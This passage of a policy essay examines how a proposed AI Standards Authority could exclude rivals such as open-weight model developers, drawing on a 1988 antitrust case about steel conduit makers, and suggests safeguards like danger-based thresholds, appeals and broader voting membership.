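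Standards can exclude rivals more directly. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private standards association with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers weren't immune from antitrust liability. An AI standard could similarly exclude open-weight models, regardless of how dangerous they are, by requiring controls that only a company hosting its own model can provide.

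Supporters of the Standards Authority can reply that it would cover only the most capable models, so a small company with a modest chatbot would pay nothing. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face the first round of assessments, although they could be covered later if their models reached the threshold. Smaller developers would also suffer if a larger company's accident turned customers against AI.

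The reply works for developers that stay below the threshold, but the Authority would set that threshold. A company exempt from assessment today might also have no vote on the rules it would have to follow once it caught up. Large customers could start to demand certification from every supplier, as they do with some security standards that began as voluntary.

A threshold based on measured danger, with published reasons and a right of appeal, would answer much of this objection. Giving votes to smaller developers and people from outside the industry would too. The working group had not settled the membership rules when the plan became public, so it could still make these changes before a launch. Without them, a developer that the Authority unfairly excluded would probably have to bring an antitrust suit, which could outlast the commercial life of its model.
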